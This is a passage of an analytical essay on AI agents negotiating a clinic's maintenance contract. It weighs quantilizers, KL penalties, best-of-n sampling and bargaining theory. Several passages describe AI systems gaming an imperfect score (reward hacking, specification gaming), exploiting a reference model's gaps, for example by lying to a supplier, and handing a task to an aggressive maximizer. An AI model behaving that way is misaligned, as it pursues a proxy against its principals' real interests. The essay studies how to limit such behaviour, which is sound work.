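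The proof allows the hidden loss to be anywhere, so a quantilizer doesn't treat very cheap deals as especially suspicious. With q at 0.6, it still signs the $50 contract a third of the time. A clinic that distrusted the cheapest contracts could exclude them and let the delegate pick between the $60 and $70 contracts, for an average true surplus of 27.5.

### When the score also omits benefits

The guarantee assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Suppose the $90 contracts came with exceptional care that saved the clinic $45. The hidden gains and losses in the base distribution would then cancel out, and a clinic that checked the average would find nothing wrong. But a delegate with q at 0.4 would never sign a $90 contract, and careless maintenance would still cost the clinic $22.50 on average.

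*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the hidden benefit of any action is at most c, the guaranteed result falls by c·(1/q − 1). It also shows that if hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only an agent that imitates the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. In the second, a car was supposed to reach the finish quickly, but it earned points for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game where a trick earned points in a way the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

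They beat agents trained to maximize the score in all three tasks. Compared with agents that simply imitated all the demonstrations, they did much better in the hopping task, though only at the strictest setting, and somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in the pinball task. A firm with good records of its own purchasing might therefore get most of the benefit by having its delegate imitate those records.

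### Penalties for leaving ordinary behaviour

Language model developers more often penalize the model for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes training on human feedback as "exponential tilting", the formula applied earlier to a delegate with old habits. The formula weights each deal's old probability by exp(score / β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty.

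If the score is the measured surplus in dollars and β is 20, the formula raises the share of $50 contracts from 20% to 43%, and the average true surplus is 22.3, about the highest a penalty can achieve here. If β is 5, their share rises to 86% and the average falls to 20.7. The quantilizer does better here because it treats all the deals in its top group alike, while the formula always favours $50 over $60 and $60 over $70.

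The penalty also lacks the quantilizer's general guarantee. It limits the KL divergence, which averages over everything the delegate does and can stay small even when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. Suppose one ordinary contract in 10,000 leads to a patient's injury, and the trained delegate signs such contracts one time in 100. Expected harm from injuries rises a hundredfold, but the divergence is only about 0.04. A quantilizer with q at 0.6 has a larger divergence, 0.51, but can't raise the risk by more than two thirds.

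The score itself can cause a similar failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores with heavy tails, where extremely high values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. With such scores, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high average under any limit on KL divergence, however tight, possibly without doing anything useful. The paper recommends a limit based on Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to large increases in the probability of rare events. The quantilizer's limit is the extreme case, because it caps how much the probability of any single action can increase.

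The clinic's price score can't have this problem because the price stays between $40 and $100. That limited range also limits how much the formula can raise the probability of any deal. With β at 20, no deal becomes more than 2.1 times as likely as before.

However, a penalty doesn't correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because the agent is still maximizing the wrong thing within a smaller space. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a bound on the loss from training on an imperfect score. The loss is at most proportional to the product of three factors: the optimization pressure, the variance of the score's error on the examples that someone has checked, and how poorly those examples cover the behaviour that training could produce. This gives the clinic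 a reason to check the maintenance under some very cheap contracts as well as typical ones, since a delegate trained on price will sign more of the very cheap ones.

### Picking the best of a few drafts

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The delegate drafts n options and uses the one with the highest score. If it drafts deals from the clinic's base distribution, the average true surplus falls from 23 with two drafts to 21.9 with five and 20.6 with ten.

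This method also limits the expected hidden loss to at most n times the ordinary one. The delegate can only choose a deal that appears among the n drafts, so no deal becomes more than n times as likely as before. For draft scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the chosen draft's score x as n·x^(n−1), which peaks at n for the top score.

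A quantilizer with q at 0.5 also limits hidden loss to at most double the ordinary loss, as two drafts do, but its average measured surplus is 42 instead of 38 and its true surplus is 24 instead of 23.

The gain from generating large numbers of drafts is too small to justify the risk. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true quality follows a normal distribution, even a perfect judge's gain from choosing the best of N drafts grows no faster than the square root of 2·log N. Going from ten drafts to a thousand roughly doubles the best possible gain but multiplies the limit on hidden loss by 100. For an imperfect judge, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on the loss from best-of-n that grows with the largest error in the judge's score.

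A softer version of best-of-n picks a draft at random but favours higher scores. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), this version approaches the exponential formula as the number of drafts, n, grows, and the gap in expected score shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* derives a tighter bound for this version than for ordinary best-of-n when the score is prone to over-optimization.

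| Method | Good setting for the clinic | Average true surplus | Largest increase in any deal's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.6 | 25 | 1.7 times |
| Best-of-n | 2 drafts | 23 | 1.8 times |
| Penalty | β = 20 | 22.3 | 2.1 times |
| Imitation | none needed | 21 | none |
| Maximizing measured surplus | none needed | 20 | 5 times |

Methods applied during the negotiation have a practical advantage for a vendor with many clients, because the vendor can change the number of drafts for each contract. A model trained on one trade-off applies it to every contract, but a hospital might want a far more cautious delegate than an office buying printer maintenance. Gans similarly argues for training models without preferences and applying the preferences afterwards, except that users who struggle to apply their preferences may do better with a model that has them built in.

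### Stopping the training early

Early stopping ends training before the model learns to push as hard as it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes research by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing an imperfect score eventually lowers performance on a more reliable one, in training and in best-of-n sampling.

Stopping training early could help, as Liu and colleagues' price-trained buyer illustrates. In the clinic's deal, training would have lowered the price it paid from about $86 to about $50. Stopping when the buyer kept half the range would have left its average price at $70. But that average can include many contracts at $50 and many at $90.

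Early stopping limits the number of training steps but not how much any step can change the way the AI handles a particular deal, so it has no guarantee like the quantilizer's. The developer also needs a separate check on care to know when to stop, because the price keeps improving even after the true surplus starts to fall.

### Two sets of theorems from 2026

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue formally for limiting optimization. In their model, a designer conveys limited information about what is valuable, and a highly capable agent maximizes a goal based on it. They prove that avoiding catastrophe would require an enormous amount of information. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of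 outcomes because few would turn out to be achievable.

This result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of any other, and that knowing what is achievable doesn't help predict what is valuable. The first assumption fits the clinic badly, since someone who knows how well the supplier works for $60 can make a good guess about $58. The clinic's losses are also limited, because the supplier refuses any price below $40.

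Another of their theorems, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent with a KL penalty. The agent's reference is an even mix of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. If some of these policies might turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a goal and a level of optimization pressure that beat the reference policies on average. The clinic's results under the exponential formula fit the theorem's name, with true surplus rising from 21 at no pressure to 22.3 and then falling towards 20 as pressure increases.

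But the theorem shows only that a suitable goal and pressure exist, and the clinic's price score might not be such a goal. If care started to suffer below $90 instead of $70, each dollar cut from the price within the base distribution would do more harm than good, and no amount of pressure towards lower prices would help.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how accurate a goal must be before unlimited optimization is safe. One theorem shows that if there are finitely many possible outcomes and none is perfect, a single wrongly scored outcome is enough for disaster. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. Its goal scores three settings correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. In a second version of the theorem, outcomes vary continuously,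 and a disastrous goal exists however small the permitted error is. The proof constructs such a goal by adding a narrow spike to the score at the worst possible outcome.

A third theorem, which bears more directly on the clinic, covers a score that includes everything people care about but weights it differently than they would. Such a score can lead to any outcome where improving one thing would mean giving up another. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent whose score includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices satisfaction completely. In the maintenance deal, even if the clinic measured care, a delegate whose score gave it far too little weight could still end up at $40 and a true surplus of 15.

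Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that disastrous goals exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They recommend designs such as quantilizers, although their theorems cover only the limit as optimization grows without bound, not quantilizers. The recommendation makes sense for the narrow spike in their proof. If an ordinary agent would reach the disastrous outcome one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.6 would reach it at most 1.7 times in a million.

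*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results in which strong optimization stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error in the score. An extremely high score is then more likely to reflect real success than a mistake. But in the maintenance deal, the score is most misleading at the lowest prices.

### Where the base distribution comes from

The clinic's base distribution was invented, and a different one would change the best setting. If previous buyers had bargained hard, with two contracts at $50, two at $60 and one at $70, imitating them would give an average true surplus of 24, and selecting the cheaper contracts would lower it. If they had been generous, with prices from $70 to $90, the delegate could safely choose the cheapest contract every time.

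A real delegate would also have to choose among negotiating plans, each with an opening offer and a schedule of concessions, because it can't sign a contract until the supplier agrees. One way is to draft ten plans in the style of the firm's human buyers, predict the price each would lead to, and pick at random from the six with the best predicted prices. The guarantee then applies to the average hidden loss those ten plans would cause. The drafts could come from a model trained to imitate human buyers, but it must preserve their variety, because a model that predicted one manager's next move almost perfectly would produce ten nearly identical plans.

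*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that imitation is also unreliable in new situations. It studies an agent that is penalized for its KL divergence from a model of trusted human behaviour. In a new situation, a careful model can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability, and the agent can choose them without departing far from the model. For example, people might never lie to a supplier about a rival quote, while the model gives such a lie a 1% probability. An agent that lies 1% of the time then matches the model perfectly, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

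Cohen and colleagues' main theorem assumes an ideal learner that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data. After any simple event that has never happened before, the agent can follow a policy with a nearly maximal score and incur only a small penalty, however safely the people in the data behaved. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. They also trained the language model Mixtral in this way and found that it exploited its reference model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

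A supplier's AI might well propose something no human buyer has dealt with, such as a discount if the clinic gives up the service log. Cohen and colleagues suggest an AI that imitates people and asks for help when it is uncertain. Their version needs too much computation to test, but the clinic could require approval for any proposal that doesn't resemble the clinic's past contracts.

### Small risks over many rounds

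A quantilizer's limit applies to one choice, and a negotiation involves several. Suppose the delegate picks each of six messages from the top 60%. Any sequence of messages becomes up to (1/0.6)^6, or about 21, times as likely as before. If the harm comes from a combination of messages, such as a bluff followed by a threat, the expected loss could rise by the same factor. The clinic can avoid this by having the delegate choose a plan for the whole negotiation at once. Otherwise the delegate would have to pick each message from the top 92% to keep the overall limit at 1/0.6, which leaves very little selection at each step.

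Separate contracts are less of a problem if their losses add up. Ten contracts with q at 0.6 then lose at most 1.67 times as much in total as ten ordinary ones. But losses may not just add up when all ten contracts are with the same supplier. One $50 contract might lead the supplier to send junior technicians, while ten might make it close its training programme. Under the base distribution, all ten contracts would be at $50 about once in ten million times. With ten independent choices at q = 0.6, this would happen about once in 59,000 times, or 165 times as often. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

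### Counterparties that adapt

The estimate of $9 in hidden losses comes from suppliers that dealt with human buyers. If suppliers learn how the delegate chooses its plans, they may change both their offers and the quality of their work, and the estimate would then no longer apply. If the clinic adds each new contract to the base distribution, suppliers can also shift that distribution over time. They would make $80 look like a low price by refusing anything below it for a year.

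But staying close to human behaviour can help when the other side is human. Researchers at Meta found this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. In 2021 they trained an agent without human data, and it learned a way of playing that fitted badly with that of agents trained on human games. In 2022 they trained Diplodocus, an agent with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other player with more than two games. Cicero, which also negotiated in plain language and planned its moves with a similar penalty, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games.

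Diplodocus and Cicero were built to win, which is exactly what the game scored. Their results show that an agent can do better against people by playing more like them, but not that playing this way protects anything the score leaves out.

Since then, some developers of language models have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without it. One of the teams argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. Dropping the penalty is sensible for maths problems whose answers a program can check, but riskier for a buyer whose score leaves out how much care the supplier takes.

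### Is a quantilizer just a constrained maximizer?

Critics can fairly call a quantilizer a restricted maximizer. Taylor proved that it gets the highest score possible under its limit on hidden losses. An agent that drafts about 1/q ordinary plans and picks the best will usually score about as well, and identifying the plan it chose takes only about log2(1/q) bits. In that sense, a quantilizer resembles a maximizer that can make only a few yes-or-no choices.

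How much this matters depends on q. At 0.6, the delegate has less than one bit of selection, and at 0.01 it has between six and seven. It would be misleading to call the delegate mild at one in a million, because it then has 20 bits, enough to find very unusual plans, and the limit on hidden losses is a million times the ordinary level.

The restriction helps with the worry that an agent with a modest target might hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing over the task is a bizarre action under the base distribution. But if one human buyer in ten hires an aggressive broker, a delegate with q at 0.6 could do the same up to one time in six.

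## When does a milder mandate weaken the principal's bargaining position?

In the examples so far, the supplier either came down to $50 or refused to go below $80, whatever mandate the clinic had given its delegate. But suppliers usually ask for more when they think the other side will give in easily. A milder mandate could then cost the clinic money even in negotiations where a hard push would not have reduced the supplier's care.

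### How two bargainers split the range

The standard prediction for a two-sided negotiation is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If the clinic's delegate and the supplier think only about the price while they bargain, the product is

(100 − p) × (p − 40),

which is highest at a price of $70. Each side then gains $30 and the product is 900, compared with 500 at a price of $50 and 675 at $85.

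*On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) lists four properties, and multiplying the gains is the only rule that has all of them. No other deal is better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions gain equally. Removing deals that the two sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. The result also doesn't depend on the units in which either side scores its deals. Because of this last property, halving the delegate's reward has no effect on the price here either. The product is half as large at every price, so it still peaks at $70.

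It is a coincidence that $70 is also the price at which care starts to suffer. If care suffered below $80 instead, the clinic would lose $15 through neglect at a price of $70, leaving a true surplus of $15. At $80, its surplus would be $20, so a weaker bargaining position would benefit the clinic.

A delegate does worse if its score is the square root of its surplus, because this makes it more cautious about losing a deal. The product becomes √(100 − p) × (p − 40), and the price rises to $80. Suppose the talks have reached $70, where each side gains $30, and each is considering holding out for one more dollar. The supplier will hold out if the risk of losing the deal is below 1/31, or about 3.2%, but the delegate will do so only if the risk is below about 1.6%. The supplier is therefore more willing to hold out, which pushes the price up. At $80 the delegate has less to lose and the supplier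 has more, so both would accept a risk of up to about 2.4% for another dollar.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*: a bargainer who is more averse to every kind of risk gets a worse deal against any opponent.

Rausser and Simon also show that the theorem is fragile. Aversion to gambles that could end in no deal or a very bad deal weakens a bargainer, but someone who is more cautious about all other gambles can still be the tougher negotiator. The clinic can therefore reduce the weight its delegate puts on very low prices without making it more averse to the risk of losing the deal.

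Suppose a milder mandate sets a stopping point, so the delegate's score rises as the price falls to a target, T, and then stays flat. Below T, a higher price helps the supplier and doesn't change the delegate's score, so the product of their gains rises until the price reaches T. Above T, the score is the same as it would be without the target, so the product still peaks at $70 unless T is higher. The price is therefore the higher of $70 and T. A target of $70 or less costs the clinic nothing, even if the supplier knows about it, while a target of $80 costs it $10.

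The same reasoning applies to a stronger delegate. If it would have negotiated a price of $50 without a target, a $70 target raises the price to $70, which leaves the clinic better off once care is taken into account. Against a supplier strong enough to get $85, the target makes no difference.

The theory of risk aversion has other exceptions. Volij and Winter note that it is strange for attitudes to risk to matter when the deal is a fixed price. They use an alternative theory that separates dislike of risk from the value of money. In that theory, making a risk-averse bargainer more risk-averse doesn't change Nash's split. In a model of bargaining as a waiting contest, the economist Martin J. Osborne found that a player becoming more risk-averse can even hurt the opponent. The standard result is still the natural warning for a clinic that writes a square-root score, because that score changes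 the value of money itself.

Maintenance contracts also carry risks that a fixed price doesn't. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave one player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player must get better terms to accept such an agreement. For the clinic, however, better terms would normally mean a lower price, which could make careless maintenance more likely.

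### Why a firm limit has the opposite effect

A delegate with a stopping point stops asking for a lower price once it reaches that point, whereas a delegate with a limit refuses any price above it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains how refusing can strengthen a bargainer's position. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he just says he won't pay more, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, his claim becomes true. A seller who knows about the bet can then only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

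If the clinic's delegate treats $60 as its reservation price, so that paying $60 is no better than having no deal, the bargaining range shrinks to $40–$60 and the Nash price is $50. A delegate that can't pay over $60 but still values the contract at $100 has much more to lose if the talks fail, so its Nash price is higher, at $60.

| Delegate's mandate | Nash price | Measured surplus | True surplus |
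|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize surplus | $70 | 30 | 30 |
| Maximize half the surplus | $70 | 30 | 30 |
| Maximize the square root of surplus | $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Stop at $60 | $70 | 30 | 30 |
| Stop at $80 | $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Never pay over $60 | $60 | 40 | 25 |
| Treat $60 as the reservation price | $50 | 50 | 20 |

Both kinds of limit improve the price, but they bring back the loss of care and risk losing the deal. Suppose the supplier's reservation price is equally likely to be $40 or $80, and both sides know which it is when they bargain. Without a limit, the Nash prices are $70 and $90, and the clinic's surplus averages 20 on either measure. If the clinic is given a $60 reservation price, it pays $50 when the supplier's is $40 and gets no deal when the supplier's is $80. Its average measured surplus rises to 25, but its average true surplus falls to 10.

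Schelling stresses that a commitment works only if the other side can see it and the bargainer can't easily undo it. The house buyer's bet is weak on the second point, because the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from it. An agent can provide a stronger commitment. If a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, a seller who knows this gains nothing by arguing for more.

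A software delegate can usually reach its principal in seconds. How often it should ask its principal to relax a constraint is a recurring design question, according to *Paying to Know* (2026), a paper on markets where AI agents buy product information. A delegate that must ask before paying more than $70 is safer for the clinic than one with no flexibility, but a supplier that knows about the approval process has a reason to hold out for more.

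A delegate can commit as firmly to a moderate price as to a low one. If the clinic knew that $70 was the right price, its delegate could make that a single visible, final offer. Any supplier with a lower reservation price would gain by accepting, and the clinic would avoid both $50 and $85. The clinic would lose the supplier that wants $80, and the tactic would fail if the supplier had already committed to $85. Schelling illustrates this danger with two people who bargain by letter. Each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

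### What stubbornness is worth

A delegate may gain from a hard line even if the supplier only suspects that the delegate can't make concessions. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a negotiation in which each side might be stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A flexible bargainer can imitate a stubborn one, so each side waits for the other to give in. The longer one side holds out, the more the other suspects that it really is stubborn.

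Suppose the delegate insists on a price of $50, the supplier insists on $85, and each round of waiting costs each side 10% of its possible gain. The supplier would gain $10 by giving in, so waiting another round costs it $1. It would gain $35 more if the delegate gave in, so waiting is worthwhile if the delegate has at least a 2.9% chance of giving in each round. The delegate would gain $15 by giving in, so waiting is worthwhile for it if the supplier has at least a 4.3% chance of giving in. In equilibrium, each side gives in at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

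The delegate is the weaker side here because it demands more. It gives in more slowly, so holding out is less convincing evidence that it is stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, the weaker side makes up for this by sometimes giving in at the start. If each side has a 5% chance of being stubborn, the delegate gives in immediately 63% of the time. A flexible delegate's expected surplus is $15, no more than it would get by accepting $85.

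If the delegate insists on $70 instead, the supplier becomes the weaker side and gives in immediately 78% of the time. The delegate's expected surplus rises to about $27. The moderate demand is more effective because the supplier loses less by accepting it. These figures are for a supplier demand fixed at $85, whereas in the full model both sides choose which stubborn type to imitate.

Abreu and Gul find that when many different demands are possible and the chance of real stubbornness is close to zero, the delays disappear and the more patient side gets more. Equally patient sides split the range evenly, so the clinic would pay $70. If the delegate is twice as impatient as the supplier, it gets a third of the range and pays $80. An instruction to finish quickly could therefore weaken the clinic's position even if it doesn't mention price.

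When software negotiates, the chance that it will be stubborn may not be small, because a simple program can follow a fixed rule indefinitely. A vendor that negotiates thousands of contracts also has a reputation to protect, and Schelling observes that a negotiator can refuse a concession by pointing to all the others who would then demand it. But the clinic would gain much less from winning such a contest than its price record suggests, because paying $50 instead of $85 adds $35 to its measured surplus and only $5 to its true surplus.

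### When both principals choose

The supplier also chooses a mandate. Suppose each principal can make its agent mild or hard, with the results in the table. When both agents are hard, a third of the negotiations fail and the rest end at $70. The last three columns are averages that count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Clinic's delegate | Supplier's agent | Price | Clinic's measured surplus | Clinic's true surplus | Supplier's gain |
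|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | $70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hard | Mild | $50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Mild | Hard | $85 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Hard | Hard | $70 if they agree | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The clinic gains more measured surplus with a hard agent, whatever the supplier chooses. It gains 50 instead of 30 against a mild agent, and 20 instead of 15 against a hard one. The supplier also does better with a hard agent in both cases. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both therefore choose hard agents and gain 20 each, although they would gain 30 each if both chose mild ones.

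Once the clinic counts the lost care, it now prefers a mild agent when the supplier's agent is also mild, because a mild agent gives it 30 and a hard one gives it 20. When the supplier's agent is hard, the clinic still prefers a hard agent. The supplier's preference doesn't change unless skimping on care at $50 saves it more than $10. If each principal chooses without seeing the other's mandate, both still choose hard agents and lose a third of the deals.

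Many suppliers may have mild agents, through inexperience or because they use a weak model. If the clinic can't tell which kind it faces, a mild delegate is the better choice when more than a third of its suppliers are mild. At exactly a third, mild and hard delegates both average a true surplus of 20. If more than half of the negotiations between hard agents failed, the clinic would do better to be mild even against a hard supplier and pay $85.

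The order of the choices can matter more than either number. Suppose the supplier has to fix its agent's mandate first, the clinic can see it, and the supplier knows that the clinic counts care as well as price. If the supplier chooses a hard mandate, the clinic will respond with a hard delegate and the supplier will gain 20. If it chooses a mild one, the clinic will respond with a mild delegate and the supplier will gain 30, so the supplier chooses mild. A mild mandate wouldn't bring a mild response from a clinic that judged its delegate on price alone, because it would answer a mild agent with a hard one.

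Reversing the order removes the benefit. If the clinic visibly commits to a mild delegate first, the supplier chooses a hard agent and charges $85.

### Mandates that the other side can see

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves a much more general result about delegates whose contracts are common knowledge. With suitable contracts, any Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, can become the only equilibrium. For example, the clinic could give its delegate a conditional mandate to settle at $70 with a mild agent and bargain hard against any other. But the theorem also covers outcomes that favour the supplier. Once care counts, a price of $95 is Pareto-efficient too, so visible mandates don't guarantee a fair price.

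A mandate has much less influence on the other side when it is hidden. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a proof by the economist Michael Katz that if nobody outside can see the contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. For example, a secret $60 limit gives the supplier no reason to lower its price, but the delegate still loses the deal if the supplier insists on $70.

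Koçkesen and Ok illustrate the difference with a game in which one player can offer a split that gives her $5 and the other player $1, or the reverse. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. He would therefore accept $1, so she offers him $1. But if he hires an agent who is paid only for rejecting the $1 offer or accepting the $5 offer, and the first player can see this contract, she offers $5.

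They argue that hiring an agent can work even when the contract is secret. The first player may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who was going to accept $1, and conclude that the contract must be tough. This argument requires that hiring is costly and that the principal can't renegotiate the contract once the game starts. It is weak for AI delegates, because firms often use them to save staff time. A supplier dealing with software therefore can't infer that the clinic told the software to be tough.

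Showing the supplier a mandate is also risky, because a delegate in Liu's tests lost its entire share of the surplus by stating its reservation price. The clinic would want to prove how its delegate behaves without revealing the $100.

### Can verification make both sides milder?

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who both use AI agents with mandates they can't cheaply override during a deal. Each agent makes its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer. The seller's mandate promises to leave the buyer a share of that value, and the buyer's mandate requires a share. They can trade only if

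(1 − promised share) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − required share) × buyer's estimate.

Two agents with identical mandates can therefore fail to agree. Suppose both mandates set the buyer's share at 30%, but the supplier's agent estimates the contract's value at $110 and the clinic's delegate estimates it at $100. The supplier's agent asks for $77, the delegate refuses to pay more than $70, and they miss a deal that would have benefited both sides.

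Xie then lets the principals choose their mandates. The seller can restrain its agent to a price that most buyers would accept, or let it aim for a higher price when it thinks the buyer values the product more. The buyer can require 5% of the estimated value, or protect itself by requiring 25%. In a numerical example without verification, the only equilibrium is for the seller to leave its agent unrestrained and the buyer to require 25%. When the seller can prove that its agent followed the restrained rule, the only equilibrium is for the seller to restrain its agent and the buyer to require 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, in units where the product is worth 1 or 3, so it would provide the proof if that cost less than about 0.24.

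The seller changes its policy to protect future business. Xie cites a field experiment in which some customers saw deep discounts on an item they had recently bought at a higher price. These customers placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. In the model, an excessive offer also damages the relationship, even if the buyer rejects it. Against a buyer who requires 5%, freedom to aim higher is worth 0.0375 to the seller. Restraint is worth 0.0545 in future business if the buyer can verify it, but only 0.0109 if not.

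That gap comes from an assumption that buyers give a seller credit for only a fifth of its restraint without proof and for all of it with proof. By Xie's figures, proof would have to raise that credit to at least 69% to change the seller's choice. The buyer's response depends on how much it loses by being protective, for example when its agent wrongly rejects good deals. Xie sets this loss at 0.223. Below about 0.220, the buyer would stay protective even against a restrained seller, and above about 0.228, it would never have been protective. The example shows that verification can soften both sides' mandates, but it softens the buyer's only within a narrow range of losses.

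The proof also has to settle the point in dispute. Evidence that the supplier's agent followed its rule doesn't help if the agents disagree about what the contract is worth. Evidence about the supplier's data might resolve that disagreement, but it could also justify a higher price. A supplier that can return under a new name has little reason to protect its reputation. Xie's paper is purely theoretical, so nobody has yet shown that firms would rewrite their mandates this way.

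Xie suggests a protocol that could get around the disclosure problem. It would check an offer against a cap the buyer committed to in advance, and report how far the offer exceeds the cap without revealing it. The clinic could then hold suppliers responsible for excessive demands while keeping its numbers private. This check would not cover the technicians' work after the deal, so a supplier could prove that its pricing agent was restrained and still send a technician who skips the inspection.

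## How much surplus do less aggressive AI negotiators lose in experiments?

Under the Nash solution, a $70 target costs the clinic nothing, while a square-root score costs it $10. Language models may not bargain as Nash predicted, so the clinic also needs to know how much softer AI negotiators give up in practice. Several experiments compare softer and harder negotiators, but only on the deals they reach. In none of these experiments could a seller do worse work after agreeing to a low price. They therefore show how much softer bargaining loses on price, but we have to use the clinic example to estimate how much loss in care it might prevent.

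### The buyer trained on price

The largest difference comes from the 30-billion-parameter buyer model that Liu and colleagues trained. They trained it against an untrained copy of itself for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, then tested it four times on each of 128 new products.

A developer who wants a milder buyer can't stop training at just any early step. Between steps 12 and 20, the buyer's offers were so low that sellers refused them, so a model from that phase would often lose the deal. A model from around step 30, when the buyer had moderated its opening offers, might suit the clinic better, but Liu and colleagues compared only the finished buyer with other models.

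The paper describes the untrained model as a naive satisficer. It was instructed to spend as little as possible, "not just reaching your budget", but it tended to open close to its budget. In a negotiation over cologne, it told the seller that $56 was its maximum, although the seller's cost was about $23.

As before, the table applies each buyer's share on completed deals to the clinic's $60 range, but its surpluses now count a failed negotiation as zero. The ordinary seller is the untrained 30-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5.4 runs at high reasoning effort.

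| Buyer | Seller | Share of range kept | Deals closed | Clinic's price | Measured surplus | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Ordinary | 24% | 73% | $86 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 44% | 92% | $74 | 24 | 24 |
| Trained buyer | Ordinary | 84% | 92% | $50 | 46 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 18% | 91% | $89 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | 41% | 75% | $76 | 18 | 18 |

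GPT-5.4 gets $22 less measured surplus than the trained buyer against the ordinary seller, but it is $6 ahead once the clinic counts care.

The untrained model does worse than both the trained buyer and GPT-5.4, and mildness can't be the only reason. A buyer whose only problem was giving in easily would close nearly every possible deal, but this one failed to close 27% of them. It also offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations, and its average reward was only 0.01. Comparing it with the trained buyer would therefore exaggerate how much surplus a buyer loses by being mild. GPT-5.4 is a better comparison because it closed as many deals as the trained buyer, although the two models differ in many other ways.

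A milder buyer gives up more surplus against the stronger seller. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer lost a quarter of its deals and GPT-5.4 as a buyer lost only 9%, but the trained buyer's average reward was still more than twice as high (0.41 against 0.18). Neither buyer got an average price below $70 against this seller, and the milder GPT-5.4 buyer paid more. If the clinic has to choose a delegate without knowing which kind of supplier it will face, the trained buyer is the better choice on these figures when more than about 40% of suppliers bargain like GPT-5.4.

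For this seller, the paper reports 0.41 both as the trained buyer's average reward, which counts failed deals as zero, and as its share on completed deals. These can't both be right, because a quarter of the negotiations failed. The table uses the reading that is less favourable to the trained buyer. On the other reading, the buyer's true surplus would be about 21.

Training made the buyer tougher, but it also helped the buyer reach deals with stubborn sellers. When Liu and colleagues told the seller to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer still closed 40% of possible deals, while no other model closed more than about 8%. A developer that weakened the training to protect the supplier's margin might also lose some of this ability.

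### Soft but competent models

A cleaner comparison would use agents that all close deals reliably and differ mainly in how much they concede. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TERMS-Bench, that comes close. The counterparty is a program with a hidden reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them, so every agent faces the same opponent. Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller.

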